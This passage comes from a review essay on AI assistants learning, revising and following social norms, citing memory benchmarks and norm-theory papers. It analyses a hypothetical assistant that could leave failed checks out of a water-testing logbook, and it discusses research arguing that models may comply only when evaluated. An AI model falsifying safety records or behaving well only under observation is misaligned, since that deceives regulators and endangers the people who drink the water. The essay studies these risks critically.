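| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama3-3B | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Session-level memory raised every learner's score, by 0.10 to 0.22 points. Most of the improvement came by the second round, and a third round did not reliably add more. In a longer run, Gemma4-E4B's score rose from 0.21 in the first round to 0.35 in the fifth.

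Liu and colleagues suggest that turn-level memory did worse because frequent updates amplify noise. A single turn may well be too little evidence for a norm. But the two memories also store different things, and only session-level memory explicitly uses the reputation score to revise what it has stored. A fairer test of update frequency would compare two learners that write the same kind of note, one after every turn and the other after every conversation.

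The main comparison also exaggerates how much learners can generalize. The program retrieved notes from two earlier scenarios, and one was always the scenario the learner was about to repeat. On scenarios they had never seen, the two most improved learners gained less, with increases of 0.12 points for Gemma4-E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B.

The notes resembled the true norms more closely than randomly paired norms did, according to a program that compares the meanings of texts. Such a program can give a high score to two sentences that share a topic but state different rules. In one Japanese scenario, the true norm was that the host commonly greets everyone with a short speech before business begins. Gemma4-E4B wrote that respecting the host's pace matters more than eagerness to start the discussion, which is sensible but leaves out the speech. The smaller Gemma model's notes were about as close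 to the true norms as the larger one's, but its reputation was lower, so it seems to have had more trouble using the norms than finding them.

Some of the gain could come from notes that remind a model of etiquette it already learned in training. The researchers therefore tried 15 scenarios with reversed norms, such as showing special respect to children instead of seniors. Gemma4-E4B's score rose from −0.42 without memory to −0.03 with it. This suggests that memory can also help with unfamiliar norms, although the sample is small.

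Using one language model as both character and judge is a weakness, because if it misunderstands a norm, both the feedback and the score can be affected. Human evaluators accepted 92% of 60 sampled verdicts, and a check of 60 successful conversations found that the character had given away a norm in about 8%. The two Gemma learners, from the same family as the judge, also gained the most. More importantly, the experiment differs from ordinary life in that the learner received a verdict after every conversation, whereas the software team's assistant got no response.

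The memory in this study kept every note, and the norms never changed. A deployed assistant would also have to decide how much to trust its notes and when to stop using them.

### How much weight local evidence deserves

A new assistant has a trained estimate of what people in general find appropriate and perhaps a few observations of one team. A standard formula in statistics combines them. The average of the local observations gets this weight, and the trained estimate gets the rest:

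weight = n ÷ (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of observations, and σ² is their variance around the local norm. The uncertainty of the trained estimate, τ², is the average squared distance between that estimate and the true local norm. The formula weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The average of n independent observations has variance σ²/n, so its precision increases with n, while the precision of the trained estimate stays the same.

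Suppose the model's trained estimate for the appropriateness of open criticism is 6 on a scale from 0 to 9, and three team members rate it at 2 on average. If σ² is 2.25 and τ² is 0.25, their ratings get a weight of 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 0.25, and the combined estimate is 5. If the trained estimate's age raises τ² to 0.75, the weight becomes 3 ÷ (3 + 3), or 0.5, and the combined estimate falls to 4. The ratio σ²/τ² is the number of ratings that the trained estimate counts for, which here drops from nine to three.

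These numbers are illustrative, and an estimate's age would rarely matter this much for everyday manners. Raising τ² by 0.5 corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.7 points, and the headphone norm would take roughly 16 years to move that far. A better reason to distrust the trained estimate is that it describes a different group. If teams typically differ from the national average by 1.5 points, τ² is 2.25 even when the estimate of that average is current. Three ratings then get a weight of 0.75 and bring the combined estimate down to 3.

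The formula needs reasonable values for both variances, which an assistant would have to guess for a new team. Like the odds form of Bayes' rule, it treats the observations as independent. It works for ratings on a scale, while the odds form suits a norm that either exists or doesn't.

### Telling a change from noise

The formula also assumes that every observation concerns the same norm. Suppose the assistant has collected 30 ratings that average 2, and the team then settles its quarrel. Three new ratings average 7, but the average of all 33 is only about 2.5. If the assistant threw out the 30 old ratings instead, three people in an unusually good mood could make it abandon a norm that still holds.

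How an assistant should respond depends on the kind of change. *CAPTURE* (2026), which is about assistants' memories of individual users' preferences, distinguishes abrupt changes, gradual changes, and recurring switches between two earlier states. It also includes context switches, in which two preferences are valid at once in different domains. Similarly, a team's members might criticize each other openly in code reviews but privately in the chat channel. An assistant should record where each norm applies. If it mistakes the difference for a change, it will overwrite a correct note.

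*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) notes that a user's sudden interest in something may reflect a short-term need or the start of a lasting preference, so a model's memory may have to treat the new preference as tentative for a while. Similarly, a week of blunt messages before a deadline may not mean that the team's norm has changed.

Knowing how often norms change helps a model decide when to revise one. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people rated their own preferences before and after events they had planned. About 17.5% of 470 events were followed by large changes in two to five of the six preferences that participants thought the event might affect. If a similar rate held for norms, the odds that an event such as a new manager's arrival had changed one would start at about 0.21 to 1. An observation five times as likely after a change as without one would raise the odds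 only to about even, and a second, independent observation of the same kind would raise them to about 5 to 1. Preferences are not norms, so 17.5% is only a rough guide, but it suggests waiting for more than one such observation before revising a norm.

A memory system can apply a simpler rule without estimating such odds. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives each note a key, which identifies its subject, and a value, which is the current claim about that subject. For the team, the key might be "where to criticize work" and the value "in private". Later evidence with the same key either supports the note or contradicts it. To estimate the note's reliability, the program adds one to the number of supporting observations, then divides by the total number of observations plus two. It withdraws the note if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations.

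That test alone reacts slowly. A note with ten supporting observations would fall below 0.3 only after 25 contradictions in a row. The program therefore also withdraws a note if fewer than 34% of recent observations support it, provided there are at least three. If "recent" means the last three, two contradictions are enough to withdraw the note.

Reacting this quickly produces false alarms. Suppose one observation in ten contradicts a norm that still holds, because someone breaks it or the assistant misreads a message. Two contradictions will occur among three consecutive observations about once every 63 observations on average. Requiring three contradictions in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every 1,100 observations, and would usually take just one more observation to detect a real change. The extra delay may be worthwhile when breaking the norm has serious consequences.

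### What forgetting costs, and what keeping everything costs

Zhou and colleagues tested their rule on programs that chose tools for a series of tasks. Partway through, the accepted tool changed without notice. After the full reversal, programs that treated every note as still valid did worse than programs with no memory, succeeding on 21.0% of tasks compared with 30.9%. Programs that could withdraw notes succeeded on 95.0%, and most of their failures came in the first few tasks after the change, before they had seen enough contradictions to withdraw the old notes.

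Clearing the entire memory after detected failures gave 79.6%, far better than keeping everything, but it threw away notes that were still correct.

These tests used scripted programs, not language models, and the success rates depend on tasks in which the right key is obvious. Memory also doesn't always help. In a test with changing user preferences, the best version with memory succeeded on 91.0% of tasks overall, which was not statistically different from the result without memory.

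Forgetting old evidence gradually has a less obvious drawback. Suppose a program multiplies the weight of every stored observation by 0.9 or by 0.5 each time a new one arrives. The next table shows the results for the 30 old ratings and three new ones. The trained estimate again counts as nine observations.

| Old observations keep | Share of local evidence from the three new ratings | Weight of local evidence against the trained estimate |
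|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 9% | 79% |
| 90% at each step | 28% | 52% |
| 50% at each step | 88% | 18% |

The model that forgets fastest responds to the change almost at once, but its stored evidence never carries more weight than two new observations. However long it works with the team, it will base more than four-fifths of its estimate on what people in general consider appropriate. Forgetting a group's past moves a model back toward the norms it learned in training, which doesn't help if the group was unusual to begin with.

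Deleting notes by age causes a similar problem for norms that matter only occasionally. If a company has its own customs for when an employee's relative dies, an assistant that deletes notes after 90 days will probably have lost them by the next time it needs them. It makes more sense to withdraw a note when newer evidence contradicts it than when it reaches a certain age. Even then, the assistant should archive the note instead of erasing it. The programs that Zhou and colleagues tested could restore an archived note when the old state came back, and people could check why it had been withdrawn.

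### Outdated notes that models keep using

Language models often fail to drop outdated notes on their own, especially when nobody announces a change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios about users. In one, a user says she cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg, without saying that she has stopped cycling. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of questions correctly.

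Its results depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When new evidence concerned the same fact as the old memory, the model recognized that the memory was outdated in 92% of cases. It applied the change to a related request 71% of the time. When the request took the old fact for granted, as in asking for a bike maintenance plan, the model objected only 30% of the time. All three rates were lower when the new evidence only implied the change, as with the broken leg. The software team's assistant could make the same mistake after the team returns to open criticism. A member who has missed the change might ask it to "send Dana the usual private note", and the assistant would probably comply even if it could answer a direct question about the norm correctly.

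This can happen even when a system finds the new evidence. The best existing memory system that Chao and colleagues tested retrieved the new evidence for 68% to 78% of questions. When that evidence first arrived, the system often found the old note too, but it marked only 3.3% of these old notes as needing an update. The researchers then built a system that checks whether new evidence invalidates older notes as it stores that evidence. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognizing outdated facts and rejecting false assumptions. The system scored only 32% and 43% on applying a change unprompted, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores without it.

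*HorizonBench* found a similar tendency in 25 models, all of which chose users' outdated preferences more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model answered 52.8% of the five-option questions correctly, though scores are lower because the benchmark includes only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history. It may also be partly reasonable for models to keep the old preference, because the conversation about a life event never states the new one and most such events don't change preferences. Adding a single sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points. Teams may therefore get better results by telling the assistant that a norm has changed than by relying on it to notice.

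Searching notes by similarity can keep outdated ones in use. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) points out that this kind of search has no way to demote them. For example, a note that a team gives criticism in private still closely matches a question about criticism after the team has dropped that norm.

Dates on stored notes help only if they are accurate. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small models a current, authoritative value together with an outdated note. The largest model, with eight billion parameters, ignored a plain outdated note but nearly always followed one whose date made it look newer than the current value. The smallest was sometimes misled even by the plain note. The larger models' mistake is partly understandable, since newer information usually deserves more trust. But a memory system can easily cause the same problem by accident. If a program rewrites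 its summary of a team's norms every night and stamps it with that day's date, a two-year-old observation will look new. The note should carry the date on which someone last observed the norm. In the study, resolving the conflict before the model saw the prompt gave nearly perfect results at all four sizes.

### Tests in which the rules change midway

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test in which a language model learns an unwritten social norm that then changes. Li and colleagues keep each norm in NormGym fixed and leave changing norms to future work. Several other tests cover part of the problem.

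The closest benchmark, *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), concerns written company rules. One AI agent reads a simulated company's documents and chats and builds a customer-support agent from them. The company's rules then change over several stages. For example, responsibility for leaked access keys moves to the security team. The new documents come without a list of changes, and outdated drafts remain among them. At each stage, the builder has to update the support agent, which then handles requests that fall under new, changed and unchanged rules. The requests under unchanged rules test whether the update has damaged knowledge that was still correct.

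In most of the failures across 15,571 conversations, the support agent already had the rule it needed. Agents handled rule changes far better with summaries that the builder compiled in advance than with raw documents, and at half the running cost. This is consistent with the advantage of settling conflicts when storing information rather than when answering a question. But the rules were in writing, so the agents didn't have to infer a change from how people reacted.

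*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests how agents respond to unannounced changes, but in tools instead of norms. An agent has several groups of tools that do the same job, and the group that works changes during a session. Some models settled into a fixed routine that left out the working tools. GPT-5.5 usually kept calling the working tools, but it also called others that no longer worked. Ye then instructed the models to reuse whatever had succeeded most recently and to switch after a failure. On a score that is high only if nearly all calls go to the working tools after every change, GPT-5.5 rose from .14 to .86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from .38 to .74, while two less capable models hardly improved.

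The same instruction would be harder to follow with norms. A failed tool returns an error, but people may respond to a broken norm only with silence, which can have several causes. An agent can also easily call two tools, but criticizing a colleague both in private and in public won't keep it from offending people.

A small change to NormGym would supply the missing test. After 100 steps, researchers could change the rule that everyone must leave by the left door to require the right door, without announcing it, and keep the old rule for a comparison group. They could then count how many steps a model takes to adapt, and how often a model in the comparison group abandons the old rule.

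### Retraining and editing the weights

A developer can put a norm into the model's weights instead of storing it in a memory. The model can then use the norm in every conversation without searching for notes. This method suits changes that affect a whole society, because one update serves all users.

Teaching norms this way takes many examples. For *NormGenesis*, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) used a language model to write 10,800 conversations in English, Chinese and Korean in which speakers follow, break or repair social norms. They report that several models trained on material from this collection gave more socially appropriate answers than models trained on earlier collections. All their experiments took eight hours on four processors, so computing power need not be a great obstacle. For a small group, data is a bigger obstacle. The software team has perhaps a handful of relevant episodes,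 and when its norm changes, someone has to write new examples and train the model again. Hong and colleagues did not set out to test whether later training would replace a norm cleanly. Training on norms also doesn't necessarily teach a model to learn new ones, as the small gains from training in NormGym showed.

Weight editing is more targeted because a developer changes only the weights that produce a particular answer. No study cited here has tried it on a social norm. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since van Adrichem and colleagues' edits changed a model's verb tenses but not the year it stated.

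Memory has a similar weakness, because a retrieved note is only text in a prompt. Prompts also often failed to shift verb tense, and the support agents often failed even when they had the right rule. Liu and colleagues prefer memory because retraining costs more and can damage a model's other abilities, but they did not test one against the other. Researchers could do so by teaching one model a norm through memory and another the same norm through retraining, then reversing the norm and measuring how fast each model adapts and what else it gets wrong.

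Memory still has a practical advantage for local norms because a team can read a note in its assistant's memory, see when someone last confirmed it, and correct it the day the norm changes. Editing a shared model to favor private criticism would change its advice to every other team. A developer can avoid this by training a small set of additional weights for each team, as Li and colleagues did for each family of norms, but the team can't read those weights to find out what the assistant has learned.

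## Whether a model should follow the norms it detects

Suppose a laboratory that tests drinking water uses an AI assistant to keep its logbook. Each morning, technicians check an instrument against a sample of known strength. The health authority requires a record of every failed check, but the technicians repeat the check until it passes and record only the last result. When one of them recorded a failure last year, her colleagues stopped eating lunch with her. The assistant has seen all of this. One morning the check fails twice and then passes, and a technician asks the assistant to record it the usual way.

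The assistant predicts the norm if it expects the technicians to resent a full record. It complies if it leaves out the two failures, and it endorses the norm if it judges that the laboratory has good reason to work this way. A model can do any one of these without the others. Many people comply with a dress code they think is pointless, and an anthropologist can predict that others will follow a custom she would never adopt. Tests that place models in chats, debates and simulated rooms count compliance as success, which is reasonable for a harmless norm such as using a lightning-bolt emoji, but in the laboratory compliance could hide a fault from the people who drink the water.

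### The argument for normative competence

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) make the fullest case for models that learn norms on the spot in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a research agenda that the Knight First Amendment Institute published. They describe a society as a group whose members punish one another, for example by criticizing or refusing to do business, for whatever a shared source classifies as wrong. The source may be a court or just a common understanding. People avoid what they expect others to punish, so social order depends on everyone making such predictions. AI agents that buy goods, hire staff or teach students will have to make them too. Together with Wynn and colleagues' paper, which Hadfield co-wrote, the argument runs roughly as follows:

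1. Norms are too numerous, too local and too changeable for a developer to list in advance.
2. Any instructions leave gaps. People fill the gaps in a contract by turning to the norms and laws around them, but those have gaps and conflicts too.
3. An agent therefore has to work out, when it acts, how the people around it would classify an action and whether they would punish it.
4. Agents that cannot do this would make many everyday decisions without regard to people's norms, and people would lose some of their power to set them. Alignment therefore requires normative competence.

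Some claims in the first premise are stronger than others. There are certainly many norms. Wynn and colleagues point out that groups classify almost every behavior as acceptable or not, so even the freedom to choose one's own books is a norm. But a model that generalizes well doesn't need a list of them, and frozen estimates of everyday American manners are already fairly accurate because those manners change slowly. The argument depends mostly on local norms, since no amount of public text would reveal what this laboratory does with its failed checks.

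The second premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't rule out fixed instructions, because a fixed instruction can refer to something that varies. "Keep to the posted speed limit" works on every road. A developer could similarly write "follow local custom unless it deceives or endangers someone" and never revise it. The third step still holds, because an agent would need to find out what the local custom is, but it could read the rules or ask a colleague as well as watch for sanctions. Of these three methods, current models are least reliable at learning from sanctions.

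The fourth step requires compliance as well as competence, a distinction Hadfield and colleagues draw. They define competence as the ability to achieve goals within a group while anticipating and avoiding its sanctions. In their formal version, a competent agent does nearly as well, across many possible communities, as one that knew each community's norms from the start. Even the best learner will fall somewhat short if it can learn a rule only by breaking it. Compliance means following the group's classifications even when nobody would punish a violation. They measure it by counting the punishable acts an agent commits, noticed or not, beyond those that would occur if everyone followed the established pattern.

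The laboratory example shows why the distinction between competence and compliance matters. An assistant that is competent but not compliant would leave the failures out of the record, because the technicians would punish it for including them and the health authority would probably never find out. Competence can therefore make an agent better at wrongdoing. A compliant assistant would still need to know whether to comply with the technicians or with the authority.

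### Harmful norms

Leibo and colleagues use the term "pathological appropriateness" for norms that do harm. They cite research showing that women are more likely than men to volunteer for thankless tasks at work, and that colleagues ask women to do them more often. An assistant that assigned such tasks by learning who usually says yes would continue the pattern. They also describe a norm against discussing politics, which can hide how unpopular an authoritarian government is.

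Hadfield and colleagues can reply that groups belong to larger groups that limit their authority. In their example, American law lets a religious community shun members who dress immodestly, but does not let it abuse children. A competent agent would identify the norms of every group with authority over the case. Here, the health authority outranks the technicians. This reply would settle many workplace cases.

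It doesn't help when the widest social order is itself unjust, as it was where the law upheld slavery. Hadfield and colleagues suspect that trying to make AI agents more committed to democratic values than people are is "neither feasible nor desirable", because it would displace the human processes that choose norms. This concern is a good reason to distrust an agent that campaigns for its own values, but a weaker reason to make an agent take part in everything its society accepts, since people can still act without its help.

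### False claims about what is normal

A user may also invent a norm. The technician could tell the assistant that every laboratory does this and that the health authority doesn't mind. Leibo and colleagues recall Tay, a chatbot that a group of users deliberately trained in 2016 to say offensive things. Tay had no way to judge whether its users were credible.

A user who wants to hide a failure would probably call the practice normal whether or not it was, so the claim is weak evidence. Old logbooks and the written procedure are better evidence because the user doesn't control them. Leibo and colleagues also suggest that a system could learn a new norm but wait to apply it until the norm has passed safety tests.

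How much evidence the assistant needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If wrongly following a claimed norm would do 50 times as much harm as wrongly refusing, the assistant should follow it only if the claim is more than 98% likely to be true. If a user claims that the team ends its messages with a joke, both mistakes would do about the same harm, so the assistant can go along if the claim is more likely true than not. Demanding proof of every harmless custom would make the assistant tiresome to work with.

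In the laboratory, though, the technician is telling the truth about what people there do. Better fact-checking would confirm that the norm exists, but the norm's existence doesn't give the assistant permission to deceive the authority.

### Passing as a member

A model might follow a group's norms only when it expects someone to check. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training tends to produce such models because developers reward behavior they can score, and a model that complies only during evaluations can earn the same score as one that always complies. The paper recommends reading gains in measured compliance as "better passing" until tests can distinguish the two.

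Hadfield and colleagues' measure counts unpunished violations, which is the right thing to count. But an evaluator can count only the violations it finds, and a model skilled at conforming would avoid leaving any. People arguably present the same problem, since nobody knows how many of their colleagues are honest only because they fear being caught. A model's hidden habit could affect thousands of workplaces at once, though, because an employer can install the same model in all of them.

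*Norms at a Price* proposes designing the system so that clearly forbidden actions are impossible, and relying on the model's dispositions and on oversight for unclear cases. The laboratory could connect the instrument directly to the log and give the assistant no way to delete entries, which would make the assistant's motives matter much less. This works only for violations that someone has anticipated, so it can protect the log but can't ensure that the assistant is tactful.

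### Groups that disagree

Suppose half of the technicians want to record failures and the other half would punish anyone who did. An assistant that inferred the norm only from punishments would follow the half that punishes.

To settle disputes like this, Hadfield and colleagues propose Model Specification Institutions. These bodies would write standards for AI agents, supply examples, and answer agents' questions as they arise. They could send a difficult case to a human jury or predict the jury's verdict, and they would regularly check such predictions against the verdicts of real juries. Democratic procedures, not AI developers, would determine who takes part. A retailers' association might use such an institution to decide whether its members' agents may drop a supplier because an elected official asks them to.

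This could suit a dispute that affects a whole industry, but it is elaborate for one laboratory, where the assistant could describe the disagreement to a manager and ask for a decision. Even a respected institution may have limited influence. Hadfield and colleagues cite research on the Turkana, pastoralists in Kenya whose elders can rule on new situations but have little or no ability to change long-standing norms.

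### Written principles with room for local custom

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish general principles for their models and let businesses and users adjust much of the models' other behavior. A principle against helping to deceive third parties would settle the laboratory case without studying the technicians, and the technician could not override it by describing local custom. People outside the company can also read a published principle and object to it.

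*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) gives another reason to build some norms directly into AI systems. Society has mostly imposed norms on the operators of AI systems and relied on those operators to control the systems. When an operator breaks the norms, as the one in the laboratory does, imposing them on the system itself can partly make up for it.

The main drawback of fixed principles is uniformity. Using a mathematical model, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) find in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that values set by a developer draw communities toward a common center, even if their members have little influence on one another. They suggest that principles that vary with context might reduce this effect. General advice can also lack authority. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) argues that models' advice is less prescriptive than any particular community would find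 adequate. It also cites research in which models often disagreed with one another about everyday dilemmas. These are good reasons to keep the fixed principles few, but they aren't reasons to reject a principle that protects a safety record.

### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment tries to make AI systems reflect the differing values of many people. Leibo and colleagues, who criticize the approach, describe several versions that Sorensen and colleagues distinguish. A model might present the range of acceptable views, let users steer it toward their own perspective, or vary its answers to match the spread of opinion in a population. Leibo and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a system learned to redistribute money in an economic game, and its policy won a majority vote among new players.

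None of these versions fits the laboratory well. A log entry can't present a range of views, and a model that the technician could steer would hide the failures. A vote would help only after someone had decided who may vote. The technicians might vote to continue as they are, but the people who drink the water would presumably outvote them if they were included. Wynn and colleagues object more generally that these methods align models with individuals or with combined preferences, not with how a group enforces its norms.

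That is a fair objection to using such methods for prediction, but asking people for their views can reveal whether they support a norm. If pluralistic ignorance sustains the technicians' rule, someone watching for sanctions would see only obedience and punishment, whereas an anonymous poll could show that few technicians support the rule.

### The theory of appropriateness

Leibo and colleagues (2024) start from the claim that societies hold together without agreeing on values because they have ways to prevent and settle conflicts, such as a shared sense of what is appropriate. They therefore see little use in searching for a single set of values for AI. They propose that the developer of a general model take responsibility for basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards, while communities adapt copies of it to their own norms. People could then choose among communities and their assistants.

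Under this arrangement, the laboratory could choose the assistant's tone and the format of its reports, but presumably not turn off a safeguard against falsifying safety records. A harder case is an extremist network that adapts its copy of the model to deny the Holocaust. Leibo and colleagues accept that this could happen, and they see no single answer to whether the developer should prevent it. Choosing between communities also protects only people who can leave, so it doesn't help someone who drinks the local water but never joined the laboratory.

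The sequel, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), explains how norms persist and does not assume that people maximize a reward. On this account, people act by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this, and they answer largely from precedent. One person who acts differently adds only a weak precedent, so changing a norm generally takes collective action. If this is right, a single honest log entry will not change the laboratory's norm, and the assistant would need a different reason to write it, such as its value to whoever reads the log.

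The sequel also treats standards of reasoning as norms, which differ between cultures and professions. This makes endorsement difficult to explain, because there is no neutral standard by which to judge a norm. This may matter less for an assistant, which can reject the technicians' norm by appealing to the norms of public health, without a neutral standard. But the theory does not establish whether the technicians' norm or those of public health should prevail.

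Other researchers want models to reason about that question explicitly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests using formal systems of normative reasoning to generate training examples or check a model's answers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points to computational models of contractualist reasoning, which roughly means working out what rules the people affected could agree to. People who drink the water could hardly agree to failures being hidden, even if the law required no record. However, explicit reasoning lets a clever user mislead the model with a bad argument as easily as with a false claim.

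Under most of these positions, the assistant should record both failures, though for different reasons. It can respect the harmless part of the custom by telling the technician first and leaving names out of the log. Whether it should also report the laboratory is more controversial. Hadfield and colleagues want AI agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with firms that break the law. Leibo and colleagues worry more about whether people will accept sanctions from machines as legitimate, and they note that even a refusal can feel like a sanction. Because the assistant may have misunderstood what it saw, it needs to be more certain to accuse its employer than to refuse to falsify a record.

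### When a model's prediction sustains the norm

A model can also influence the norms it predicts. Suppose new technicians at hundreds of laboratories ask their AI assistants whether people record failed checks, and the assistants correctly answer that most do not. On Bicchieri's account, the belief that most others follow a norm helps keep it in place, and the answer gives technicians that belief. An accurate prediction could therefore prolong a norm that most technicians dislike.

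*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a model learns beliefs from its users and repeats them, and the users take its answers as independent confirmation. The model then learns again from the now more confident users. In the paper's mathematical version, one model and N − 1 users estimate an unknown quantity. The model gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model's belief a weight of λ₂. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group is certain never to settle on the truth. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1.

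The result assumes that nobody corrects for the double counting and that users don't talk to one another. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and other forces may counteract the loop. The error could be harder to notice with norms than with facts, because a false belief about what others expect can come true once enough people share it, and a later survey would then confirm the model's answer.

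Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real use is mixed. They examined 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year, and measured the variety of users' ideas about morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downward at all three changes of model version they could study. When they controlled for differences between users, all six of their measures pointed toward less variety after a version change, but only two results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and aren't certain what caused the drops. The variety of ideas in users' messages can also fall without any change in the norms that groups enforce.

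Tomašev and colleagues model social conditions that call for steadily drifting values, to which users adapt at a rate w. An assistant pulls users toward its estimate of their past values with strength α, and it updates that estimate at a rate λ. Users then lag behind by (1 ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ) steps. With the paper's default settings (w = 0.05, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces it to 24. If the assistant never updated its estimate, the equations imply that users would change only a third as fast as social conditions.

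The delay can also slow change in the social environment if institutions adjust to what people value. When institutions adjust at the same rate as users, the default assistant reduces the pace of change by a third.

These figures come from equations and simulations, not from observations of people, and the slowdown follows from the assumption that the assistant pulls users toward their own past. An assistant that told users what had recently changed could have the opposite effect. Tomašev and colleagues also treat adapting to current conditions as beneficial, though they acknowledge that resisting some social changes can be morally necessary.

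Learning faster from users reduces the delay in Tomašev and colleagues' model, while giving users' beliefs more weight strengthens the feedback loop in Qiu and colleagues' model. These results seem to support opposite remedies, but the models differ in whether users contribute anything new. An assistant learns something when a technician reports that her laboratory began recording failures after an inspection, but it may also wrongly count as new evidence a claim she is repeating from another assistant. A system could reduce this risk by recording where each observation came from and giving more weight to behavior that no assistant had advised. This will become harder as more people consult assistants before they act.

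Influencing individual users doesn't necessarily change a norm. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cautions that habits people carry over from their dealings with AI don't by themselves show that institutions have changed. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), whether a machine's wording becomes a norm depends on routines, imitation between organizations, and who has authority over official language. An assistant's phrase in a logbook template that every laboratory copies could therefore do more to change a norm than the same phrase in thousands of private chats.

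Researchers could test for such effects in workplaces that adopt an assistant at different times. Before and after the assistant arrives, they would ask employees how appropriate they find various behaviors and how they think their colleagues would answer. Comparing these answers with those from workplaces that don't yet have an assistant would show how much the norms were changing anyway.
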